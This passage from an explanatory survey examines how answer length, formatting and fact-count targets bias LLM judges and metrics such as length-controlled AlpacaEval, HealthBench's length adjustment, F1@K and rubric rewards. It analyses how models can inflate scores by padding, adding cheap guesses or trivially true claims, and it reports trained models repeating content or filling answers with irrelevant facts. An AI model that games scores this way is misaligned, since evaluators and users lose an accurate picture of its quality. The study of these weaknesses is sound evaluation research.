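Formatting had an even larger effect on most of the judges. When Soumik gave them the same content both as plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five favoured the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Since long answers tend to contain more headings and lists, a correction based on length alone may treat an effect of formatting as an effect of length.

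Some evaluators avoid the problem by controlling how much the models write. *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step instructions, found in early experiments that a wordier version of a procedure could score higher even though its content was unchanged. Each model now receives the number of steps to write, an instruction to use one concise sentence per step, and the same three examples. This brought the models' procedures much closer in length to the reference procedures. The approach works because instructions have a natural format that every model can follow, which is not true of most questions.

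### Equal scores at different lengths

A grader with a reference answer might favor long answers less than a judge that only compares two texts. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against rubrics that included the official answer where the exam board had published one.

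Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of +0.60 to +0.74, depending on the grader. But a comparison of the two models suggests that the graders did not strongly prefer length itself. Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as many as Luna's 230, yet their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's three sets of answers hardly differed in length but covered the whole range of quality, from 0.790 to 0.934.

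According to Lin, the better answer to a given question is longer because it covers more of the rubric. Across writers with different styles, length no longer indicates coverage, so the correlation disappears. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

The correlation may have a simpler cause. To check the grading, Lin added a sheet with the official answers and a blank sheet, which every grader marked zero. Lin doesn't specify whether the correlation includes them. If it includes the blank sheet, that sheet alone could produce most of the effect, because it is always the shortest and scores lowest. Even if the six other answers all tied in score, the rank correlation would be +0.61. This would also explain how the correlation could be so high when the two models with the most different lengths scored the same.

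The equal averages are better evidence, but they come from only two models. Claude's answers might have been slightly worse in content and gained a little from their length, which would produce the same result. The scores were also close to full marks, so extra text had little room to raise them. Padding Luna's answers and grading them again would be a more direct test. The finding shouldn't be extended to long medical rubrics without an official answer, where a grader can give undeserved credit on many more criteria.

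### Predicting the result at equal length

Experiments can show that a judge has a bias, but a leaderboard also needs a way to correct for it. The best-known early correction is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers to each prompt had the same length.

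The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(quality difference + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + prompt effect)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length influences the comparison, and s is the typical size of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, going from 3,000 to 4,000 extra characters matters less than going from 0 to 1,000. The prompt effect accounts for prompts on which the model does unusually well or badly.

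The second step sets the length difference to zero, predicts the result for every prompt and averages the predictions. Suppose that on one prompt the quality difference is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt effect is zero. The predicted probability of winning is σ(0.8), or 69%. At equal length, the length term is zero and the probability falls to σ(0.2), or 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or verbose and comparing the results with its normal answers. Before the correction, the concise version won 22.9% of the time and the verbose version 64.3%. Afterwards the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The concise version still lost more often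 than it won, but that isn't necessarily a failure of the correction, since the concise answers may have left out things that mattered.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a similar correction for its votes in August 2024, called *style control*. Arena computes ratings with a logistic regression in which each model has one coefficient, its strength. Style control adds coefficients for the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. A model's rating then reflects its expected win rate against answers in the same style. Length mattered far more than the formatting features. With style control, GPT-4o mini dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made the style-controlled ranking its default.

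Both methods learn from answers that happened to differ in length. If better models tend to write more, the regression has to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and it can do so incorrectly. Even a perfect estimate of the result at equal length may not be the right score. A model may write more because it knows more, and the correction would then remove part of a deserved lead.

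### HealthBench's length adjustment

OpenAI measures the effect of length more directly on scores for HealthBench, its medical benchmark. For the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, it ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. Since the same models answered the same questions at each setting, differences in ability between models can't create the slope.

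The adjustment is

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000)

where length is the number of characters in the final answer. An answer of exactly 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. The slope c differs between the four versions of the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 100, each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points on the main set and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that even leading models find difficult. The cost is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' requests, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where all the models score about 95 and have little left to gain.

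GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters on the main set, 2,222 over the 2,000-character reference length. The penalty is 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, so its score falls by 13.3 points, from 64.2 to 50.9.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
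| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 goes from the highest score to the lowest. Before the adjustment, the ranking of these five models is exactly their ranking by length.

The choice of 2,000 characters has no effect on the ranking, since using 3,000 instead would raise every model's score on the main set by the same 6 points. The slope does affect it. When a verbosity setting makes a model write more, the slope measures the combined effect of the added padding and the added useful text, so the adjustment also removes credit for useful detail. A model keeps an advantage only if its extra text earns more points than OpenAI's models typically gained by writing that much more.

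OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses the same four slopes. On the main set, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.6 before the adjustment, below GPT-5.5's 58.4. But Sol's answers average only 1,764 characters, so it gains 1.4 points while GPT-5.5 loses 1.9, and Sol finishes slightly ahead, at 57.0 to 56.5. On HealthBench Professional, Sol wrote less than GPT-5.5 and scored higher both before the adjustment (64.1 against 57.2) and after it (60.5 against 51.8), so its lead there doesn't depend on the slope. OpenAI now recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models because it believes differences on the older set are becoming too small to distinguish from noise.

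### Credit for short answers

The length adjustment is linear, so the credit keeps growing as answers get shorter. A 200-character answer gains 10.8 points on the main set and 14.1 on Hard, and neither of OpenAI's two cards mentions a limit on this credit. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same procedure to a medical model from the Korean internet company NAVER, averages the adjusted scores of all the answers before limiting the average to between 0 and 100. Under that rule, a model that returned only empty answers, and so met no criteria for good or bad content, would score 12.0 on the main set and 15.7 on Hard. For comparison, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, a capable open model, has an adjusted score of 18.5 on Hard in NAVER's tests.

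No serious developer would submit an empty model, and the largest credit in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is 2.0 points. The problem is more relevant to training, where a model could learn that a very short reply to a hard question gets a safe score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* has a partial safeguard. Its adjustment is also linear, with the median length of ten models' answers as the reference length, but any answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero. This prevents a dangerous answer from gaining points by being short, although a harmless but useless one still can. Adjusted scores also can't go below zero, so making a bad answer longer doesn't lower its score further once it reaches zero.

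Within the normal range of lengths, the adjustment raises the break-even probability for adding a passage above zero. Suppose a criterion is worth 5 points on the 100-point scale and a model could add a 250-character passage that might meet it. On the main set, the adjustment deducts 1.5 points for the passage, so adding it raises the expected score only if it is more than 30% likely to meet the criterion. This threshold is 39% on Hard and 15% on Professional.

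The length adjustment deducts points for each character, whether or not the content is true. Naming a possible diagnosis in 20 characters loses about 0.12 points on the main set, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 2.4% chance of earning the 5 points. The adjustment therefore discourages long explanations much more than bare lists of guesses. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where their search model began listing candidates after a length penalty stopped it from padding.

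### Writing to the adjusted score

Once developers know the formula, they can choose the length that gives the best adjusted score. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a clinical system in which several AI agents research a question, reason about it and write the answer. They evaluated it on all 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional. One version's answers averaged 4,383 characters. For a later version, they told the agents that write and check the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but keeping details such as doses, time limits and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters.

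With GPT-5.4 as grader, the adjusted score rose by 1.1 points, from 61.66 to 62.72. The shorter answers had 1,594 fewer penalized characters, which reduced the penalty by 4.7 points. The raw score must therefore have fallen by about 3.6 points, from roughly 68.7 to 65.0, assuming that Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied the adjustment without a floor for individual answers.

The paper argues that shortening the answers removed none of the content that the rubrics reward, because the number of answers with a score of zero fell from 83 to 80. That count doesn't measure whether answers scoring above zero lost points, and the arithmetic suggests that many did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead, the score fell from 67.71 to 65.85. It isn't clear whether the Gemini scores include the length penalty. If they do, the loss of rubric points was larger, about 6.5.

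The 1.1-point gain under GPT-5.4 is also small compared with the random error of about 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report for each score. The comparison is more precise than that error suggests because both versions answered the same questions, but the gain is still weak evidence.

Tuning of this kind isn't necessarily gaming. Readers get 36% less text, and the answers lose about 5% of their rubric points. A busy doctor might gladly accept that trade, but the missing 5% might include an important warning. Neither grader measures whether the trade is worthwhile, because both apply the same rubric. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest asking clinicians which lengths they find most useful. They also object that the current penalty applies to references and patient-specific warnings, and they propose exempting references and supplementary material that make an answer easier to check.

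### KMed-31B before and after adjustment

KMed-31B shows how much an apparent advance can depend on length. NAVER built it by training Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly with rubric rewards on simulated medical consultations. It had the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard of the models compared, including much larger commercial ones. NAVER labels this result as unadjusted and, in an appendix, gives length-adjusted scores for four models in their normal mode, without extended reasoning. The lengths below are calculated from the difference between each model's raw and adjusted scores.

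| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Length on Hard | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Length on Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 | 50.20 | 43.10 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 | 62.36 | 59.08 | 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 5,500 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 | 37.92 | 34.17 | 3,300 |

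After adjustment for length, KMed-31B drops from first place to third on Hard, 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead over the model it started from shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. On Professional, where scores rise less steeply with length and its answers grew less, the lead shrinks only from 12.3 points to 8.9. Training therefore seems to have improved the model by more than the extra length would predict, but by much less than the raw scores on Hard suggest.

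NAVER's breakdown of the raw scores on Hard supports the same conclusion. Completeness rose from 21 to 46 and accuracy from 35 to 44, while communication quality fell from 73 to 70. The gain in accuracy is some evidence that the answers improved, but length could also explain it if many of the accuracy criteria require a particular correct fact, since a longer answer has more chances to include one.

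The adjustment can also confirm an improvement. NAVER prompted four models to point out missing information and check the user's assumptions. All four scored higher on Professional with the prompt than without it, both before and after the adjustment.

### How much depends on the slope

The slope comes from OpenAI's models, and other models may gain more or less from extra text. The grader may also matter, because a more lenient one would probably give more credit for each added sentence. NAVER used GPT-5-mini, whereas OpenAI's original reports used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional.

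Readers who know both models' raw scores and lengths can check how much the ranking depends on the slope. Dividing the higher-scoring model's lead by its extra length gives the slope at which the lead disappears. The table shows this calculation for several comparisons in which the model that wrote more had the higher raw score.

| Higher raw score | Compared with | Benchmark | Lead | Lead disappears at (points per 500 characters) | Slope used |
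|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | Main | 1.1 | 0.42 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Main | 8.5 | 2.18 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main | 2.8 | 2.55 | 2.99 |
| KMed-31B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | 3.3 | 0.67 | 3.92 |
| KMed-31B | Claude Opus 5 | Hard | 3.6 | 1.36 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional | 5.6 | 1.19 | 1.47 |

GPT-5.1 would lose first place to GPT-5 even if the true slope were a seventh of OpenAI's estimate, but it would fall to last only if the slope were at least 73% of that estimate. KMed-31B's fall on Hard would also hold with a much lower slope. The other two reversals are more sensitive to the slope: GPT-5.5 would stay ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the main set if it were 15% lower, and Claude Opus 5 would stay ahead of Sol on Professional if it were 20% lower.

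The MDIA results give a rough idea of how much the true slope can vary. Cutting 1,594 characters lowered that system's raw score by about 3.6 points, or 1.1 per 500 characters, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 1.47. Its agents had instructions to remove filler first, which probably explains why the deleted text was worth less than average. But the difference of about a quarter is enough to change either of the two fragile rankings.

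The effect of length on score is also unlikely to be linear. A rubric has a limited number of criteria, so an answer that already meets most of them has little to gain from more text. In MDIA's results, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 71. These groups contain different questions, so the averages don't show how lengthening a single answer would change its score, but they fit the expected pattern of large gains at first and small ones later. If that pattern is right, a linear correction subtracts too little for the first few hundred characters and too much for very long answers.

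A developer can avoid borrowing a slope for the length adjustment by running each model at several verbosity settings with the grader that will produce the final scores. This would give a curve of score against length for each model. Comparing two curves at the same length would not require assuming that the effect of length on score is linear or the same for every model. These runs would cost several times as much as a single run. If that is too expensive, publishing the raw score and average length alongside the adjusted score, as OpenAI does, at least lets readers try a different slope.

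## Scores with a set length or number of facts

An evaluator can decide in advance how much a good answer should contain by setting either a maximum length or the number of facts that earns full recall. Unlike a length adjustment, which deducts points for long answers after grading, this doesn't require estimating how many points to deduct. But the chosen number affects which system scores highest, and developers who know it can tune their systems to match it.

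### Limits on length

ROUGE, long the standard score for automatic summaries, began as a recall measure. It counts how many of the words and phrases in human-written summaries also appear in the machine's summary. Longer summaries contain more of them, so the summarization contests that used ROUGE in the 2000s set a length limit, often 100 words.

While there is room left under a limit, adding any claim that might match a listed item raises expected recall. Once the text is full, a new claim has to replace an old one, which raises expected recall only if the new claim is more likely to match for the space it takes. This favours short claims. For example, a 200-character explanation with an 80% chance of matching one item gives 0.8 matches on average, while ten 20-character names with a 10% chance each give one match in the same space.

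NIST's score for definition questions, which Voorhees introduced, was more lenient. It allowed an answer 100 characters per listed nugget, vital or okay. A longer answer kept all its text, but its precision fell to the allowance divided by its length. NIST set β to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005. Voorhees found that this crude measure matched people's impressions of answer quality well enough.

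Suppose the list has five vital nuggets, and a 300-character answer contains two of them and one okay nugget. The answer's recall is 0.4 and its precision is 1. The writer could add 500 characters that might contain a third vital nugget.

| β | Score before | After adding nothing of value | After adding a vital nugget | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.387 | 0.545 | None |
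| 3 | 0.426 | 0.397 | 0.588 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.595 | 5% |

At β = 1, 500 characters are too many even for a certain hit. At the values NIST used, a small chance is enough.

The allowance can also help a writer offset the penalty for padding. An okay nugget doesn't raise recall, but it adds 100 characters to the allowance however briefly the writer states it. Adding a 40-character okay nugget to the 800-character padded answer raises its precision from 0.38 to 0.48 and its score at β = 3 from 0.397 to 0.407.

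### Two limits for the same requests

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney et al., 2026) describes a NIST competition in which the length limit changed the ranking. Systems search news stories in four languages and write a report in English for a particular reader, such as an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America. Each of the 61 requests came in two versions, with limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters. The organisers cut off anything past the limit before grading, so there was no penalty for exceeding it. Lawrie and colleagues report that most runs exceeded the limit, although only four of the 13 teams averaged more than 2,000 characters on the short version.

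Each request has a list of about 16 questions, and coverage is the share of them that a report answers in sentences backed by their citations. Human assessors graded the short reports, and the best systems covered less than a quarter of the questions. A program graded both short and long reports and gave higher scores, with top coverage of 50% for short reports and 64% for long ones.

The organisers' baseline system wrote the same reports, averaging 1,319 characters, under both limits, and the program gave it a coverage of 0.498 both times. F1 here combines coverage with the share of sentences that have sound citations. By that score, the baseline ranked second on the short version but 29th on the long one, because other systems had used the extra room. The system that ranked first on long reports had tied for 17th on short ones. Its coverage was 0.500 on short reports and 0.638 on long ones.

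Some of this reshuffling may be noise, since the rank correlation between coverage at the two limits (0.58) was about the same as that between the program and the human assessors on the short reports (0.55). But noise in grading doesn't explain the baseline's fall, because its score hardly changed while nearly all the others rose. The baseline is a good choice for a reader who wants one page, since the human assessors ranked it first by F1 on the short version, but another system would be better for five pages. A length limit makes a comparison fair at that length, but the result may not hold at others.

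### Counting facts up to a target

Length limits control how much a system writes, but measuring coverage still requires a list of the items an answer should include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that open questions usually lack such a list because nobody can write down every claim that an ideal long answer might include. A biography of a president could mention thousands of true and relevant facts, and two excellent biographies might share few of them.

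In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed F1@K, which replaces the list with a target number. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Then:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if the answer has no supported claims.

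*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the score to test models trained for factuality, describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants. It says that only a highly factual and sufficiently detailed answer gets a high score, but the formula is less strict than that. With K = 64, an answer with 64 true claims and 64 false ones scores 0.667, the same as one with 32 true claims and no false ones.

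Some tasks have a natural K. In *Precise Information Control*, the model receives a list of claims and must write a text that includes all of them and no others. K is the length of the list, and a claim that is not on the list counts as unsupported even if it is true. For an open question, someone has to choose K, and any true statement can count toward it.

### When another claim raises F1@K

As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

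F1@K = 2S / (K + S + N)

This is the ordinary F1 with K in place of the length of the reference list, so adding a claim again raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being supported is more than half the current score. Suppose K is 64 and an answer has 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones. Its score is 40/89, or 0.449, so another claim raises the expected score even if it is only 23% likely to be supported. Adding ten claims that are each 30% likely to be supported raises the expected score to 0.465, while expected precision falls from 0.80 to 0.66.

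If the writer keeps adding guesses that each have a 30% chance of being supported, the score rises until the answer has 64 supported claims, which takes about 147 guesses. The answer then contains 172 claims, 63% of them unsupported, and scores 0.54.

Once an answer has K supported claims, recall is at its maximum and only precision can change. A new claim then raises the score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of the answer's existing claims that are supported. The required chance therefore jumps at K. With K at 64 and 16 unsupported claims in the answer, it is 44% just before the 64th supported claim and 80% just after. A model that adds its claims from most to least certain should stop at K, because every later claim is less certain than the average of those already included.

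But a writer can always find statements that are almost certain to be true, such as "New York is a city in the United States". Adding one raises F1@K unless the answer already has at least K supported claims and no unsupported ones. The gain is much larger below K. One such statement adds 0.017 to the score of the answer with 20 supported claims, but only about 0.0015 to the one with 64. Adding forty would still raise the longer answer's score from 0.889 to 0.929.

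Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and object that recall can exceed 1, so they report precision and the number of supported claims separately. The objection about recall applies only to versions without a cap. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) cap recall at 1 in the *VERISCORE* formula, as the definition above does. Without the cap, 2S / (K + S + N) would apply at every length, guessing would remain worthwhile past K supported claims, and an answer with 200 supported claims and no errors would score about 1.5 when K is 64.

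A system that knows K can write just enough claims to reach it. If 80% of its claims usually find support, it needs roughly 80 claims to reach a K of 64. Getting a model to write more is easy, and the accuracy of the extra claims in Zhao and colleagues' longest biographies was far above the break-even probability for any number of supported claims below K. To test this strategy directly, researchers could ask one model for different numbers of facts and score all its answers at several values of K.

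### Training on F1@100

The closest thing to such a test is *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which trains models on the score. Huang and Chen labelled a model's answers good if their F1@100 was above 0.75 and bad otherwise, then trained the model to write more like the good ones. By that rule, an answer with 59 correct claims and no errors is bad, since it scores 0.742, while one with 90 correct claims and 49 wrong ones is good, at 0.753.

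They also labelled individual sentences, and a sentence was good only if all its claims had support. Errors in a long answer could therefore still count against it. To keep the model generally helpful, they mixed in ordinary preference data, which show which of several answers a judge liked better. Removing parts of this recipe shows what each part did to Gemma-2B, a small model from Google:

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
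|---|---|---|
| None of these | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| One round, ordinary preferences only | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| One round, plus labels for whole answers | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| One round, plus labels for sentences | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| Three rounds with everything | 86.5 | 79.6% |

The second row shows the score's bias most clearly. Training on ordinary preferences, without factuality labels, lowered precision by 7.5 points but raised F1@100 by 7.1. If the averages are treated as coming from a single answer, the formula implies that the model went from about 67 claims to 97, and from 15 unsupported claims to 29. Only about half of the added claims were supported, but that was enough to raise the score because the break-even probability at the start was 31%.

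The factuality labels then raised both scores, so training on F1@K doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The sentence labels probably helped because they penalised errors in responses of any length.

Huang and Chen trained two other models in the same way. The supported claims below are the number of claims multiplied by precision.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1@100 |
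|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 67 → 135 | 52 → 108 | 77% → 80% | 61.7 → 86.5 |
| Phi3-Mini | 82 → 107 | 61 → 84 | 74% → 78% | 66.9 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 122 → 133 | 87 → 104 | 72% → 78% | 80.0 → 87.3 |

Two of the three models ended with just over 100 supported claims, the point at which more claims stop raising recall. This would be expected if the models had learned the target, but Huang and Chen didn't repeat the training with another K, so it could be a coincidence. The extra claims were also mostly true, and about 82% of Gemma's had support.

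The test prompts asked for as many details and examples as possible, so long answers were appropriate there. Gemma also wrote more when asked for biographies, which grew from 27 claims to 52. Because precision barely changed, unsupported claims rose from about 12 to 21.

The printed formula for recall divides all claims by K, not only the supported ones, so adding even a claim that is certainly false could raise the score. An answer with 50 claims, all supported, would go from 0.667 to 0.671 if it added one false claim. The formula is probably a misprint, because the published results fit the usual definition much better. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reported score is 61.6, while the usual definition gives 61.4 and the printed one gives 66.0.

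When Amatya and colleagues tested the released Llama-3-8B version, its gain came from accuracy alone. The number of claims stayed near 46 per answer, while unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When they retrained Gemma-2B themselves, without the ordinary preference data, F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. Answers shrank from 705 words to 593 but became denser, with 10.0 claims per 100 words instead of 7.7, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. A check on answer length would have missed the extra claims because the answers got shorter.

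### Where K comes from

Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. The highest K was 32, for LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs. K was 26 for biographies, and the lowest was 11, for ordinary requests to ChatGPT.

When K is set to the median number of claims in an answer, it includes unsupported claims, which don't count toward recall. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims, and only 55% were supported. At that accuracy, an answer of median length has a recall, precision and score of 0.55, so a model can raise the score of a typical answer by adding guesses that are each at least 28% likely to be supported.

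It also makes the target depend on which models take part. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using the K that different groups of models would have produced. "Chen's method" is their shortened version of the training used by Chen and colleagues. FAITH is a method whose model ended up answering in about three words.

| Models that set K | K | Untrained model | Chen's method | FAITH |
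|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The scores shift by more than 0.1, a larger change than most of the training methods achieved, but the methods stay in the same order. On a second set of questions, only two nearly tied methods change places. This stability is unsurprising, since all the methods started from the same model and all except FAITH wrote similar numbers of claims. In the main comparison, however, raising K from 20 to 23 on biographies eliminated the only significant gain by Chen's method.

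When models differ more in length, their ranking can easily reverse as K changes. Suppose one model makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and another makes 60, 45 of them supported. At K = 20 the shorter answer scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.86. The longer answer scores higher from K = 25 on, and at K = 60 it scores 0.75 while the shorter one scores 0.48.

Something similar may have happened to two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Song and colleagues' tests. The June 2023 version averaged 56.0 and wrote about 16 sentences per answer, while the November version averaged 43.5 and wrote about 9. Song and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to the lower recall of short answers. They conclude that F1@K favours longer outputs, and question whether longer answers should always be preferred.

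Using a single K for a whole set of questions most penalizes answers to those that need only a short one. With K = 20, a correct answer that makes one claim scores 0.095, and adding 19 more true claims raises it to 1. Wanner and colleagues' nugget lists suggest how much the required content varies, with an average of about 3 vital nuggets for questions with one right answer and about 10 for open-ended ones.

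*Beyond Precision* calls fixed targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. Neither can be inferred from how many facts current models usually include. If developers train their models to reach the current median, the median will also be higher in the next comparison.

Publishing scores at several values of K would help readers see whether a ranking depends on K. To work this out themselves, readers need the claim counts for each answer, not just the averages. The untrained model in Amatya and colleagues' main test averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per biography. Those averages give an F1@20 of 0.50, but the actual average score was 0.37, because some biographies contained many supported facts and others few.

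### True claims of no interest

Scores with a target number of facts also count every supported fact equally. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticizes F1@K for not showing which facts are missing. An answer can contain K supported facts without including the one the reader was looking for.

Amatya and colleagues asked a model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model had been trained with Chen's method, in a first run that left out the reward for relevance. It replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do, including that they consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reward's precision term. A score that high requires at least 13 supported claims, so the answer's F1@20 would be at least 0.79, compared with an average of 0.37 for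 the untrained model's biographies.

The same checker counted song titles as separate claims, and gave credit twice for calling a woman a community leader.

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant claims by having a language model judge whether each claim answered the prompt, then recalculating the scores. On a general set of fact-seeking requests, the untrained model's F1@19 fell from 0.615 to 0.500. Chen's method, this time with the relevance reward, fell from 0.626 to 0.489, moving from slightly ahead to slightly behind. Neither difference between the two models was statistically significant. On biographies, Chen's method stayed ahead.

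The filter was too strict. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true effect of irrelevant claims is therefore smaller than these figures suggest.

### Reference lists and weights

Instead of setting a target number, *Beyond Precision* uses retrieved documents to list the facts an answer should cover. Its lists for LongFact questions averaged 7.4 facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of them with about 60 claims per answer, and GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% with about 38. GPT-4o mini had higher precision (38.6% against 28.6%) and therefore a higher F1 (36.8 against 30.4).

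F1@K could have hidden this difference. Multiplying the number of claims by precision gives about 17 supported claims per answer for Gemini and about 15 for GPT-4o mini. On these rough averages, the two models would tie at K = 100, and Gemini would lead at any higher K. But the list shows that Gemini's extra claims covered almost none of the additional facts in the documents.

But the reference list includes only facts from the retrieved documents, so a good answer gets no credit for facts that retrieval missed. In *Beyond Precision*, only 8% of the claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies had support in the retrieved Wikipedia text. Amatya and colleagues found support for 35% of the same model's claims with web search, and for 14% when they checked only the person's Wikipedia article. The two studies used different sets of people, but the gap suggests that the retrieval in *Beyond Precision*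 missed a good deal of evidence.

A list also allows important facts to count more. The simplest weighting counts only vital nuggets. Wanner and colleagues proposed it in October 2025 and tested it on the answers from which a model had removed the key fact.

| Type of question | Nuggets counted | Recall, original answer | Recall, key fact removed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | All | 27.7% | 19.1% | 31% |
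| One right answer | Vital only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 48% |
| Open-ended | All | 24.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 40.9% | 29.9% | 27% |

Counting only vital nuggets made recall much more sensitive on questions with one right answer. On open-ended questions, where evaluators most often use F1@K, it made little difference. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether a person's birthplace matters more than their profession in a biography. The test may also make the metric look better than it is, because the same model, GPT-4o, chose which fact to remove and which nuggets were vital.

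*Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, uses finer weights. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to the fact's importance:

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all facts on the list

A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has no weight, so including it does not raise the score. To compare models by fact importance, the paper reports unweighted recall for the most important fact, the top five and all facts. Models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

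Weights reduce the reward for minor facts, but enough minor facts can still outweigh a major one. Suppose a list has one key fact with an importance of 1 and nine minor facts with an importance of 0.25 each. An answer that gives only the key fact has a weighted recall of 0.31, while one that gives only the nine minor facts gets 0.69. Without weights, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.90. The break-even probability for adding another claim is still zero, because wrong claims don't lower recall.

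Wanner and colleagues also tried a rule that failed any answer missing even one vital nugget, however many minor facts it included. On questions with one right answer, 54% of the original answers failed, compared with 68% of those without the key fact. The rule was of little use on open-ended questions, where 87% of the original answers failed, compared with 91% of the altered ones.

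## Rewards that combine coverage with precision

A length limit or a target number of facts restricts how much a model can gain from padding but doesn't identify which parts are padding. Several newer training rewards assess an answer part by part, combining the share of wanted items it covers with the share of its parts that are correct. In some designs, a part must also be needed. Adding a doubtful part then risks lowering the reward, as it does under an F-score. How much the reward falls depends on what counts as a part and how the reward combines the two shares.

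### Dividing credit among sentences

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to stop the growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues had found under rubric rewards. In one of their examples, a model trained on the standard rubric reward was asked whether allergies cause coughing. It gave a reasonable answer, signed off and then started over. It did this three times and listed the same three antihistamines four times.

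Their reward, called FORK, keeps the rubric score as its measure of recall and uses the same rubric to measure precision:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, which gives the recall.
3. For each criterion met, the grader lists every sentence that helps to meet it. These sentences share one point of credit equally, and a sentence can collect credit from several criteria.
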